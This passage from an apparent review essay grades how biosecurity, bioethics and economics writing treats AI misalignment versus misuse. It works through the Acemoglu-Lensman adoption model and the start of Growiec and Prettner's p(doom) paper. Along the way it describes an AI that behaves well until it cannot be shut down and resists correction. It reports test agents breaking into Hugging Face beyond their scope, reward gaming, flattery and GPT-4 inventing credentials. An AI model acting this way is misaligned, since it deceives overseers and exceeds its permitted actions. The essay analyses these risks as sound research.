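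Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, focus more directly on AI agents. They argue that an agent's possible actions matter as well as the information its model can provide, so an agent that can order materials or control laboratory robots may need formal controls. Their proposals include limits on its tools, human approval for outside actions, and logs that reveal tampering. The danger they name is that agents could turn a person's broad goal into steps that used to require expertise.

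Misalignment is absent here too, but the same controls would help against it. A person who has to approve each outside action can stop both an agent working for a criminal and one that has misunderstood its task. The omission is therefore less serious than in de Lima and colleagues' paper. It could still matter in testing, because someone who thinks only about malicious users may never check whether an agent misleads the person approving its actions.

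At least some of these specialists accept that AI agents could cause harm without an attacker. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, is mostly about malicious people. But it also warns that, without careful oversight, AI agents "may pursue scientific advances in unexpected ways" and unintentionally raise the risks. Hendrycks signed it, and so did five co-authors of the 2026 papers: Kevin Esvelt (Wang and colleagues), Tom Inglesby (Hanke and colleagues), and Sarah Carter, Beth Cameron and Steph Guerra (Aveggio and colleagues). Signing a long statement is weaker evidence of their views than writing that sentence would be, but these five are unlikely to reject the idea.

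### Virologists who doubt the misuse story

Biosecurity papers concentrate on misuse, but interviews with virologists suggest that this is not because experts agree it is the better-established danger. For *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) contacted 84 people and interviewed 21 between May and July 2024. They analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists.

Several doubted that AI could design worse pathogens than nature does, or do anything that scientists can't do routinely. Some also questioned why an attacker would use AI, since deadly biological agents already exist and biology is unpredictable enough that another kind of weapon might be easier. They were even more doubtful that general-purpose AI could help a novice plan experiments in detail. Everyone who was asked what would prove that an AI model could design a new pathogen wanted at least some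 laboratory evidence.

Walsh and Gronvall also asked an open-ended question about the risks of AI in the life sciences. The answers they report include dangerous research, faked data, wrong information, loss of public trust and young scientists who never learn the underlying skills. None involves an AI system with goals of its own. This is weak evidence about what individual virologists believe, because Walsh and Gronvall summarised common themes and didn't count how many people held each view.

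The choice of interviewees is another reason for caution. Most didn't use AI routinely in their research, and all worked at American institutions. Walsh and Gronvall found most of the people they contacted through publications on virology policy, and many virologists had recently argued that proposed US rules would cover too much useful work. People may be slower to accept that a danger is real if they expect it to bring new restrictions.

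Later results have also weakened the doubts about what AI can do. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-designed viral proteins worked as intended in the laboratory, and Hanke and colleagues cite AI-generated genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Neither result shows that a novice could make a weapon or answers the virologists' question about why an attacker would choose AI. But de Lima and colleagues published their table the month the interviews began, when the evidence for misuse was still thin enough for many virologists to doubt it. They wrote about misuse anyway, so thin evidence alone can't explain why they left out misalignment.

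## A medical ethics paper that calls extinction talk a distraction

De Lima and colleagues never explained why they dropped rogue AI. Jecker, Atuire and three other bioethicists (2024) do give reasons for paying such dangers less attention. In *AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, they argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The article opens with a Buddhist tale about a hare that decides the world is ending when a fruit falls on its head. Other animals join it in a stampede until a lion calms them down. The tale suggests that the danger is imaginary, but the bioethicists' own argument is more cautious.

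### The argument step by step

Jecker and colleagues take their definition of existential risk from a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The definition covers anything that threatens to end intelligent life originating on Earth, or to make that life permanently and drastically worse. They admit that it leaves open how likely or severe a danger has to be, but they like its breadth, since it includes pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

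The definition doesn't specify how AI would cause the catastrophe, but the paper's main example is a loss of control in which an autonomous AI system wipes out humanity. It also mentions Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because making paperclips is its top goal. The paper presents this as one of the frightening ways "doomsayers" imagine AI, but doesn't explain what is wrong with the reasoning behind it.

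The paper asks how likely extinction from AI is but gives no number. It quotes Bostrom and Ćirković, who wrote that AI was not an "ongoing or imminent" catastrophic risk but might be the main long-term challenge. Their view was reasonable in 2008 but is weak evidence about AI in 2024. The paper also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known advocate of the view that AI could cause extinction, who wrote that we have no statistics for AI catastrophes as we do for asteroid strikes. But he adds in the same passage that we have no precise model that could rule such a catastrophe out, so the passage supports uncertainty rather than a low probability.

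The paper assumes that nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential risks. It calls this plausible but doesn't argue for it. Toby Ord, whom the paper quotes on our duties to future generations, ranked misaligned AI well above the rest.

From this assumption, the paper argues that it would be inconsistent to halt AI development because of the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons. That is a fair point, although we could also fix the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons. The paper adds that most discussions of extinction from AI ignore other existential risks. That claim fits badly with the 2023 open letter the paper quotes, which names pandemics and nuclear war.

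Jecker and colleagues argue that extinction makes good headlines, so people give it too much weight and neglect more immediate threats. They also think that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates on ethics, because their companies profit from AI. In *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release about the article, Jecker went further and suggested that these leaders know that fear of distant disasters can hide present harms. The release gives no evidence for this.

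The article has little evidence that talk of extinction has distracted anyone. It cites a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said AI tools could entrench bias in data and 55% said they could make fraud easier. Jecker and colleagues use the poll to show that present harms trouble many people. The poll is a poor test of the distraction claim because it asked about AI in science, but if anything it counts against the claim, since the scientists had these worries in a year full of headlines about extinction.

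Their first priority is fairness in the move to societies that depend more on AI, especially for historically disadvantaged groups. The present harms they list are biased algorithms, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. They also want more attention to benefits, such as the two antibiotics that researchers discovered with AI's help.

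The paper does not give a strict ranking, however. In its summary table, it advises readers to take seriously an AI system that could wipe out humanity, other existential risks, present harms and large benefits. It even suggests ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, including a safety culture and safety measures early in a system's development.

Jecker and colleagues include both misuse and something close to misalignment in their list of present harms. Faked campaign videos are misuse. They also describe how the language model GPT-4, when asked how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, claimed to have a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes. No attacker was involved, and GPT-4's developers presumably didn't want it to make up a personal history. Jecker and colleagues sort dangers by size and by when they occur, whereas the biosecurity papers mostly sorted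 them by who was to blame.

### Longtermism and its funders

The authors blame much of the attention to extinction on longtermism and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They argue this most sharply in a companion blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024). They write that predictions of doom sell too well, make other harms look trivial, and steer investors towards philosophers who work on AI's future threats. They also accuse both movements of being too uncritical of existing political and economic institutions. They say a critique of AI should start with the power of the big technology companies, whose pursuit of profit can hide discrimination and the exploitation of workers.

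The article itself adds more philosophical objections. Longtermists claim to represent all of humanity, but the best-known ones come from a narrow group in the technology industry and effective altruism. Their ethics is mostly utilitarian, meaning it adds up everyone's wellbeing impartially. Jecker and colleagues contrast this with African traditions of ubuntu, which give more weight to community and allow some partiality towards people alive now. They also argue that if AI ended humanity, the people who would have been born later would not be wronged, because they would never exist.

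Some of these may be good objections to longtermism, but worry about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism. An AI system that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people alive today, including the disadvantaged groups the authors want to protect. Federspiel and colleagues based their call for a moratorium on the precautionary principle, which applies to present people as much as to future ones.

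The funding doesn't show that the warnings are wrong either, though it could help explain why they are so prominent. And not everyone in the industry promotes fear of extinction. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues, makes much the same complaint as the ethicists.

### Two claims that need different evidence

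The ethicists argue that extinction from AI is improbable, or too speculative to deserve much attention. They also argue that discussing it has drawbacks even if the danger is real.

Critics often argue both that fears of human extinction are exaggerated and that they are a distraction. Richards and his co-authors make both claims, and so did the UK House of Lords, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the global South. The Lords warned that these fears must not distract policymakers, although their committee accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with discussion of "actual risks". The economist Daron Acemoglu has also complained that talk of extinction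 is a distraction.

To judge the first claim, we need arguments about questions such as how likely AI systems are to develop misaligned goals and whether people could still shut them down. Measuring attention can test only the second claim, and even a clear result wouldn't be enough to decide what should come first, because that also depends on the size of the risk. A 5% chance of AI killing everyone would probably justify taking some attention from other problems, but if there were no chance at all, the attention would be wasted even if it were taken from something unimportant.

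### What happened when people read extinction headlines

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments on separate groups, with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

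Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

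The stories did make people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 (first) | Up 0.12 |
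| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 (second) | Up 0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 (second) | Up 0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the chance of false positives. After the adjustment, only the 0.18 rise in the first row was statistically significant. The 0.42 fall narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted P value of 0.051.

That fall is the only result that supports the distraction claim, and it deserves some weight, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval for that experiment from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. The third experiment was not an exact repeat of the second, though, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement about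 immediate harms instead of just one.

People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is a little odd because existential harms include human extinction.

The experiments have obvious limits. Participants read five headlines once, while the ethicists are worried about years of coverage. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through the publicity of 2023, so any lasting effect it had would already have been present in everyone's answers. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. Attention is usually limited, so the experiments would miss a person who is just as worried about biased algorithms as before but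 no longer has time to read about them.

### Journals, funders and legislators

This last limit matters even more for institutions. A journal has limited pages, a foundation has a limited budget, and a parliament can debate only so many bills. An editor might be as worried about biased algorithms as ever and still give the space to extinction because it attracts more readers. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public and measured opinions rather than decisions, so their results are weak evidence about what such an editor would do.

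*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim that extinction talk distracts individuals, but says they leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

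There is some weak evidence that talk of extinction has not distracted legislators. The governance texts that the MIT AI Risk Initiative rated covered privacy and unreliable systems more widely than AI pursuing its own goals, so talk of extinction has not pushed ordinary problems out of them. But we don't know how much more the texts would have included about bias or privacy if nobody had mentioned extinction.

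A better test for journals would compare what they published before and after the open letter of May 2023. The ethicists would have a much stronger case if articles on biased medical algorithms became rarer in journals that began covering extinction, but not in similar journals that ignored it. A similar test for funders could check whether each foundation's new grants for work on extinction replaced grants for work on present harms or came from new money. Headlines alone would be a poor guide to funding, because a topic can get a lot of publicity and very little money.

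### Replies from other ethicists

Several ethicists responded in the same journal, not all of them critically. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, agreed with the article and criticized longtermists more bluntly. She argued that longtermists can make uncertain benefits outweigh definite harms to people alive today by counting an unlimited number of future people, and that the conclusion often serves their own status, power and profit. This is a serious objection to some utilitarian calculations, but it has less force against someone worried about AI killing people in the next few decades.

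Corsico (2024), in *Existential risk and the justice turn in bioethics*, placed the dispute within a wider shift in bioethics towards questions of justice. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, proposed a compromise, a "multigenerational bioethics" that would consider future risks and present needs together and draw on several ethical traditions.

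Jecker and colleagues answered their commentators in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024). In its opening lines, available on PhilArchive, they agree with many of the commentators' points and say that some raised concerns they had not considered. They focus on the tension between existential risk and justice today, which many of the commentators had noticed. How to weigh these dangers against each other is a natural question for an ethics journal, while whether an AI system could really escape human control is a more technical one.

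### Why the grade is "rejected"

The article's grade for misalignment is *rejected*, but the case is borderline. Jecker and colleagues raise the possibility of an AI system destroying humanity and give reasons to pay it less attention: nobody can forecast it, interested parties exaggerate it, and other dangers are at least as likely. They still conclude that readers should take it seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible. They also say almost nothing about how a system might become misaligned. They reject the danger's prominence more than the danger itself. *Mentioned* would be defensible for their treatment of misalignment alone, but it would hide that much of the article argues against emphasising the danger.

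*Absent* would be wrong for a different reason. When a biosecurity paper leaves out loss of control, readers have to guess whether the authors doubted the danger, thought it irrelevant or never considered it. Jecker and colleagues state their reasons, so others can check them, as Hoes and Gilardi did for the distraction claim in general. But an ethicist convinced by the argument might next write about biased algorithms without mentioning extinction. That article would be graded *absent*, even though its author had a considered reason for the omission.

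## An economic model in which disaster means harmful use

Jecker and colleagues asked how much attention the dangers of AI deserve. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) used a mathematical model to answer a more exact question: how quickly should businesses adopt a technology that could turn out to be disastrous? Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman were both at MIT, and Acemoglu went on to share the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for his work on institutions and prosperity.

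They write in their abstract that AI presents "new risks from potential misuse", and in their model a disaster means that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. The phrase about misuse was already in the working paper and stayed in the version published in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024), so the journal's editors probably didn't impose it.

### How the model works

In the model, each of an economy's many sectors starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and at first nobody knows whether it will. The authors' examples of harm include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks carried out with AI.

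If the disaster happens, every sector that uses the new technology causes damage each year. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a propagandist with better software can do more harm. Sectors then go back to the old technology if they can, but some cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after the models had clearly harmed learning.

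The model has ten quantities. The values in the last column are made up for the example below and are not the authors' own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Qₒ and Qₙ | Quality of the old and new technology | 1 and 1.2 |
| gₒ and gₙ | Yearly growth in each quality | 0.01 and 0.03 |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Qₙ | 2 |
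| ρ | Yearly rate at which society discounts the future | 0.05 |
| μ | Current belief that there will be a disaster | 0.1 at first |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is to be one | 0.1 |
| η | Probability that a sector can't switch back | 0.5 |

Society learns by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it is likely to show itself sooner or later, so each quiet year is a little evidence that there won't be one. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the speed at which the belief falls:

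dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

When λ is 0.1, the odds of a disaster halve about every seven years, so a belief of 10% falls to about 5% after seven quiet years. The authors summarize this as "no news is good news".

They then ask what an ideal planner would do, meaning someone who counts all the harm to society and cares only about the average outcome. The planner should adopt the new technology in a sector when

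αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The square brackets contain the cost of being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. The first term is the value of everything the old technology would have produced, and the second is the damage from the new one minus what it still produces. Dividing by ρ − g is the usual way to value a stream of income or losses that grows at rate g. The planner multiplies this cost by μλ, the current yearly risk of a disaster, and by η, the probability of being stuck.

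### A worked example

With the values in the table, switching raises output by 0.2 a year. But if the sector is stuck after a disaster, it produces 1.2 and causes damage of 2.4, a net loss of 1.2 a year that grows with the technology. The present value of that loss is 1.2/0.02, or 60. The sector also gives up the old technology's output, worth 1/0.04, or 25, so the total loss from being stuck is 85.

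At a belief of 10%, the risk of both having a disaster and being stuck is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. The expected loss is therefore 0.425 a year, about twice the gain, so the planner should wait. The expected loss equals the gain at a belief of about 4.7%. If the qualities stay fixed, the belief takes about 8 years to fall that far.

The wait depends heavily on η. If no sector could ever switch back, η would be 1, the belief would have to fall to about 2.4%, and the wait would be about 15 years. An AI system that resisted being switched off would push η towards 1, so misalignment could justify a longer wait even if nothing else in the model changed. Such a system might also trap every sector at once instead of a random half, but only the average probability of being stuck matters to this planner, because she is indifferent to risk.

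Fixed qualities make the effect of learning easy to see, but they are unrealistic because the new technology's main advantage is that it improves faster. If the gap widens at the rates in the table, the loss from waiting grows each year, and adoption should start after about 4 years with η at 0.5 or 9 years with η at 1.

### Faster progress, slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's main result is that adoption should be gradual. The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Under reasonable conditions, adoption is slow at first and accelerates once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

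They also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, for two reasons. A disaster does more damage when the technology is better, and faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it. In the example, raising the new technology's growth from 3% to 4% increases the loss from being stuck from 85 to 145, and the belief has to fall to about 2.8% instead of 4.7%. Even though the gap also widens faster, the wait increases from about 4 years to nearly 7.

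The authors' example assumes an initial belief of 20% that there will be a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive and cause yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Their numbers, put into the adoption condition, imply that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, so faster growth makes adoption start earlier but finish later. These dates are only illustrative, since the authors acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values behind them.

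Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the firm in the example would suffer damage of 1.2 times the technology's quality, while society would suffer 2 times. The firm would then do best to adopt at any belief below about 10.8%, so it would switch immediately, although the planner would wait. To prevent this, a government could tax the use of the new technology by the difference between the expected damage to society and to the firm. This tax would start at 0.24 a year, a fifth of what the sector would produce with the technology.

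The right tax differs between sectors, and governments may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors may adopt the technology at any time, while high-damage sectors must wait until a set date, by which time it should have proved relatively safe. They show that some version of this policy is better than no regulation if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage and sectors otherwise differ only in how much harm they could do.

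### A system that behaves well until nobody can stop it

The equations don't specify who causes the damage, so a rogue AI system could replace the propagandist without changing them. But the substitution is harder to reconcile with the model's assumption about learning, which is that years without a disaster are informative about the risk however few sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this partly on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. This is reasonable for fraud or disinformation, because criminals have little reason to leave a useful tool unused for ten years.

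A misaligned system might have such a reason. If it could tell that people would shut it down for misbehaving, it might behave well until they no longer could. Armitage raised a similar worry about AGI. If a dangerous system did behave this way, a quiet decade would be just as likely with it as with a safe one, and Bayes's rule would leave the belief unchanged. In the example, the belief would stay at 10%, above the 4.7% threshold, and with fixed qualities adoption would never begin.

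| When adoption begins in the example | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet years are informative, qualities fixed | 8 years | 15 years |
| Quiet years are informative, gap widens | 4 years | 9 years |
| Quiet years carry no information, qualities fixed | Never | Never |
| Quiet years carry no information, gap widens | 11 years | 37 years |

The conclusion that the planner never adopts the new technology therefore depends on the technologies' qualities staying fixed. If the new technology keeps improving relative to the old one, in some sectors it eventually becomes good enough to justify the risk, even if nobody learns anything. With the paper's own numbers and no learning, at most about 70% of sectors would ever adopt it in the slower-growth case, and at most about 10% in the faster-growth case, however good it became. In the remaining sectors, the technology could do so much damage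 that the planner would never accept the risk.

Simply removing the learning is a problem because the calculation keeps the same yearly risk of disaster. That makes sense if developers release a new system every year, and last year's good behaviour tells us little about this year's system. It makes less sense for a single system that waits for an opportunity to cause a disaster, because it would pose no danger until then. The timing of that opportunity would also probably depend on how many sectors relied on the system, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the disaster's timing doesn't depend on adoption. They made this assumption mostly for simplicity, and note that early adoption might increase the risk or help people learn.

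Misuse can also be hidden, and misalignment visible. A government that had planted AI-written malware in a rival's power grid would probably keep it dormant until a war, while the boat-racing agent in Hadshar's review misbehaved in full view of its makers. The model depends on whether the danger comes with warning. Misuse usually does, so a model built around misuse can rely on waiting.

Developers can also learn about AI systems before a disaster by testing them, reading their reasoning, or studying their internal workings. The model leaves out this kind of learning and has no minor incidents, so the belief can only fall until a disaster strikes, whereas a real planner would become more worried after a near miss.

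The difference also affects policy. In the model, the ideal tax eventually falls to zero if belief in a disaster falls faster than the technology improves. If we learned nothing from quiet years, the tax would instead keep rising with the technology's quality. The sandbox's opening date would also need some other justification, such as a test that a system could not pass by pretending.

### Existential risk in the text and footnotes

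In their first sentence, Acemoglu and Lensman mention the argument that AI could cause extinction, but they describe it as part of the fear that people will use AI for "nefarious purposes". They distinguish the two more clearly in a footnote two paragraphs later, where they write that many experts fear either that AI's capabilities will pose existential risks or that people will misuse it. They cite the 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks that Google DeepMind led.

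They also discuss two earlier studies of the choice between economic growth and extinction, one by Charles Jones and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Jones, who commented on their draft, had pointed out that their way of weighing damage against output may not be suitable for existential risk, and they concede this in another footnote.

They based their starting belief of 20% on a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, and they doubled that figure to cover "non-existential misuses of AI as well". Half of the probability in their illustration therefore comes from existential risk, which the rest of the paper hardly discusses.

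The paper only just qualifies for the grade *mentioned* on misalignment. The authors refer to existential risk from AI's capabilities and separate it from misuse, but they never describe a system with unintended goals. They also don't explain why they chose misuse. Misuse may have been convenient, since economists already have well-developed tools for firms that ignore the harm they do to others. Acemoglu has explained his own views in essays that Lensman didn't co-write and may not agree with.

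### Acemoglu's early case against worrying about superintelligence

Acemoglu made a similar argument two years before the model. In a 2021 article for the *Washington Post*, he acknowledged warnings about superintelligence from Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, then told readers to fear AI for "what it is now". He discussed lost jobs and China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, and concluded that people should stop worrying about evil superintelligence.

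The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021) that present harm is no evidence against future harm, just as the hurricanes climate change is already causing are no evidence that it can't cause famine in 2100. He also found the evidence of present harm weaker than Acemoglu suggested. A study Acemoglu co-wrote found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but found no detectable effect across whole occupations or industries.

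Alexander's other objection bears more directly on the model. He argued that electricity also helps governments run prison camps, and that any general-purpose technology makes evil more efficient along with everything else. Superintelligent AI would be different because it would be a new kind of actor, "whose ethics we have only partial control over". Unlike electricity, it might behave well in order to be deployed. If Alexander is right, experience with earlier technologies is a poor guide to how much we could learn from years of using AI without a disaster.

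Alexander suspected that Acemoglu had no real interest in superintelligence and used it to attract readers to an article about something else. This would be an example of communication strategy, but Alexander was guessing at the motive. He had better grounds for writing that Acemoglu told people to ignore the danger without giving any argument against it in the article.

### The 2024 essay and Corporation X

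Acemoglu did make such an argument three years later, in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024), an essay for Project Syndicate. He objects that talk of alignment treats AI systems as if they had personalities. He thinks what matters is who controls a technology, what they want and which rules they have to follow. His example is a driver's use of a car as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, an attack he says no amount of research on car safety would have prevented.

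He then considers the reply that a superintelligence would need to have the right goals because nobody could contain it. He calls AGI "highly unlikely", but argues that misuse would be the more immediate danger even if it were coming. If AGI arrived in 2040, AI systems would already be extremely capable in 2039, and people would still be in charge of them, perhaps at a company he calls Corporation X. That company could use its systems to destroy democracy, or destroy it accidentally while enriching its shareholders. The threat people associate with AGI would then arrive a year before AGI itself, and aligning the AGI wouldn't remove it.

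This is a good argument that alignment isn't enough. A system that perfectly obeyed a tyrant would be aligned with its user and terrible for everyone else. But the argument doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary, because a later danger can still be the larger one. If Corporation X turned out to be harmless in 2039, people would still need to be able to control its AGI in 2040.

The argument also depends on AI systems staying under human direction until they are close to superintelligence. Acemoglu says that if systems start to act for themselves before AGI, the date when they do so should replace 2040 in the argument. But systems might act for themselves long before they are superintelligent. AI would then be fairly ordinary in the year before that date, and Corporation X would not have the powers the argument gives it.

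The essay's grade is *rejected*. Acemoglu names alignment and explains why he thinks the debate focuses too much on it. His main reason combines skepticism about AGI with a view about power, a subject he has studied throughout his career. He also blames hype, since talk of superintelligence attracts talent and investment to the industry. Jecker and colleagues made a similar complaint about technology leaders the same year.

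### What changed in 2026

In interviews during 2026, Acemoglu still talked mainly about power and work. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that in June Acemoglu dismissed about 80% of the public discussion of AI as speculative or close to fictional. He wanted more attention to corporate power and to the jobs and wages that AI might take away.

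In July, nearly 200 economists and technology figures signed a statement that AI might change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In the passage Fortune (2026) quoted, the risk they named was large-scale job displacement. The signatories included Acemoglu and his fellow co-directors of MIT's Stone Center, according to the centre's notice, *We Must Act Now* (2026). A short statement about economics is weak evidence of what its signatories think about loss of control, but it does show that people can expect AI to become radically more powerful and still name job loss as the danger.

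By then Acemoglu had become more impressed by the technology. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), an interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said that models had advanced faster than he expected in his earlier forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, though he still thought useful applications were developing slowly. In August he praised AI's mathematical proofs and told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that only someone with their "head in the sand" could see the models as parrots.

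Acemoglu's clearest statement about misalignment followed a series of security breaches. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning log that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) called it "obvious" that current models do things that conflict with human objectives. He asked whose objectives those were, since the leaders of AI companies have different interests from most workers. But he also described preventing rogue superintelligence as "more urgent" than making AI serve society as a whole.

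That is a considerable change from 2024, when he thought the most immediate danger was misuse by people. He still saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". Someone who fears loss of control could agree with this but doubt that companies will train and monitor their models well enough.

Acemoglu attributes the breaches to what he calls distorted intelligence. Developers reward models for scoring well on narrow measures such as user approval, completed tasks and test results, and the models learn to cheat, flatter and hide what they have done. He suspects that retraining an entire model for each new task makes this worse, because each added skill may distort its behaviour elsewhere, though he admits that nobody can be sure. In the Norwegian edition, Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), he says the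 usual interpretation of the breach treats the model like a supercar that wants to take the wheel from its driver. He thinks it may be more like a car with faulty steering and brakes. His remedies include measures that are harder to game and models limited to a clearly defined field such as legal work.

This essay's grade is *developed*. A system that games the measure its makers chose is misaligned by the ordinary definition, like the boat in the racing game. Acemoglu doubts the later steps to loss of control, but he analyses the first step in detail and treats it as a danger. The breaches are also relevant to his model with Lensman, because they show that some misaligned systems misbehave early enough for people to notice, and that experience can make people more worried as well as less.

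The economist Joshua Gans, who had also commented on the 2023 draft, challenges the contrast between distorted intelligence and superintelligence in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). He argues that a system can be both, and that this is the traditional concern of AI safety researchers. He traces the concern to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which is dangerous because it is extremely good at pursuing a badly chosen goal. Gans seems right, because a system with a distorted goal can still become more capable, and greater capability makes the distortion more dangerous.

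Gans nevertheless opposes keeping AI inside a few safe fields, because that would limit experiments to a small number of people and slow discovery. He expects society to learn to manage distorted AI as it has learned to manage distorted people, mostly by dealing with problems after they appear. That works only if the early problems are small enough to recover from. It also assumes that people learn about AI by using it. In the 2023 model, they learn just as quickly while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman had listed such experiments, in which a few sectors adopt the technology first, as a subject for future research.

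## An economics paper on AI takeover that journals kept rejecting

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, and Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, modelled a disaster caused by AI itself. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI drives humanity extinct or permanently strips people of power. Growiec and Prettner asked how much of this risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much it should pay to eliminate it. They set misuse aside after noting that it makes the total danger larger than their estimates. Their paper therefore *develops* misalignment and only *mentions* misuse, the reverse of the paper by Acemoglu and Lensman, which modelled a disaster caused by harmful use.

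Growiec has complained that seven journals rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers, and that an eighth rejected it after review. This is the most direct evidence of editorial filtering in the cases so far, although a publisher has since accepted the paper.

### From takeover to extinction

Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the future at four points:

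| Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|
| p₁ | transformative AI arrives |
| p₂ | it takes over, if it arrives |
| p₃ | its goals are misaligned, if it takes over |
| p₄ | nobody can correct its goals later, if they were aligned at first |

Extinction can follow from goals that are wrong at the start or from goals that go wrong later, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, or about 19% in total.

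A takeover in this sense means that AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. It needn't be violent. Companies might hand over those decisions willingly, because a company that waits for a human manager would lose to one that doesn't. Growiec and Prettner also think people can't have explosive growth and keep control, because slow human decisions would hold up everything else.

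In their best case, which they call cornucopia, the AI wants what is good for people, accepts corrections and runs a fast-growing economy for their benefit. They then describe five ways this could fail:

- The AI doesn't care about people at all and uses their resources for something else.
- Its goal leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or oxygen.
- Its goal includes something that kills them, such as a new and highly addictive drug.
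- Growth has side effects, such as pollution, that build up while the AI refuses to change course.
- The AI stops working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

The second failure occurs when an AI maximises only part of what people consume. Producing anything else uses resources without advancing its objective, so the AI will supply as little of the rest as it can.

### How much risk is acceptable

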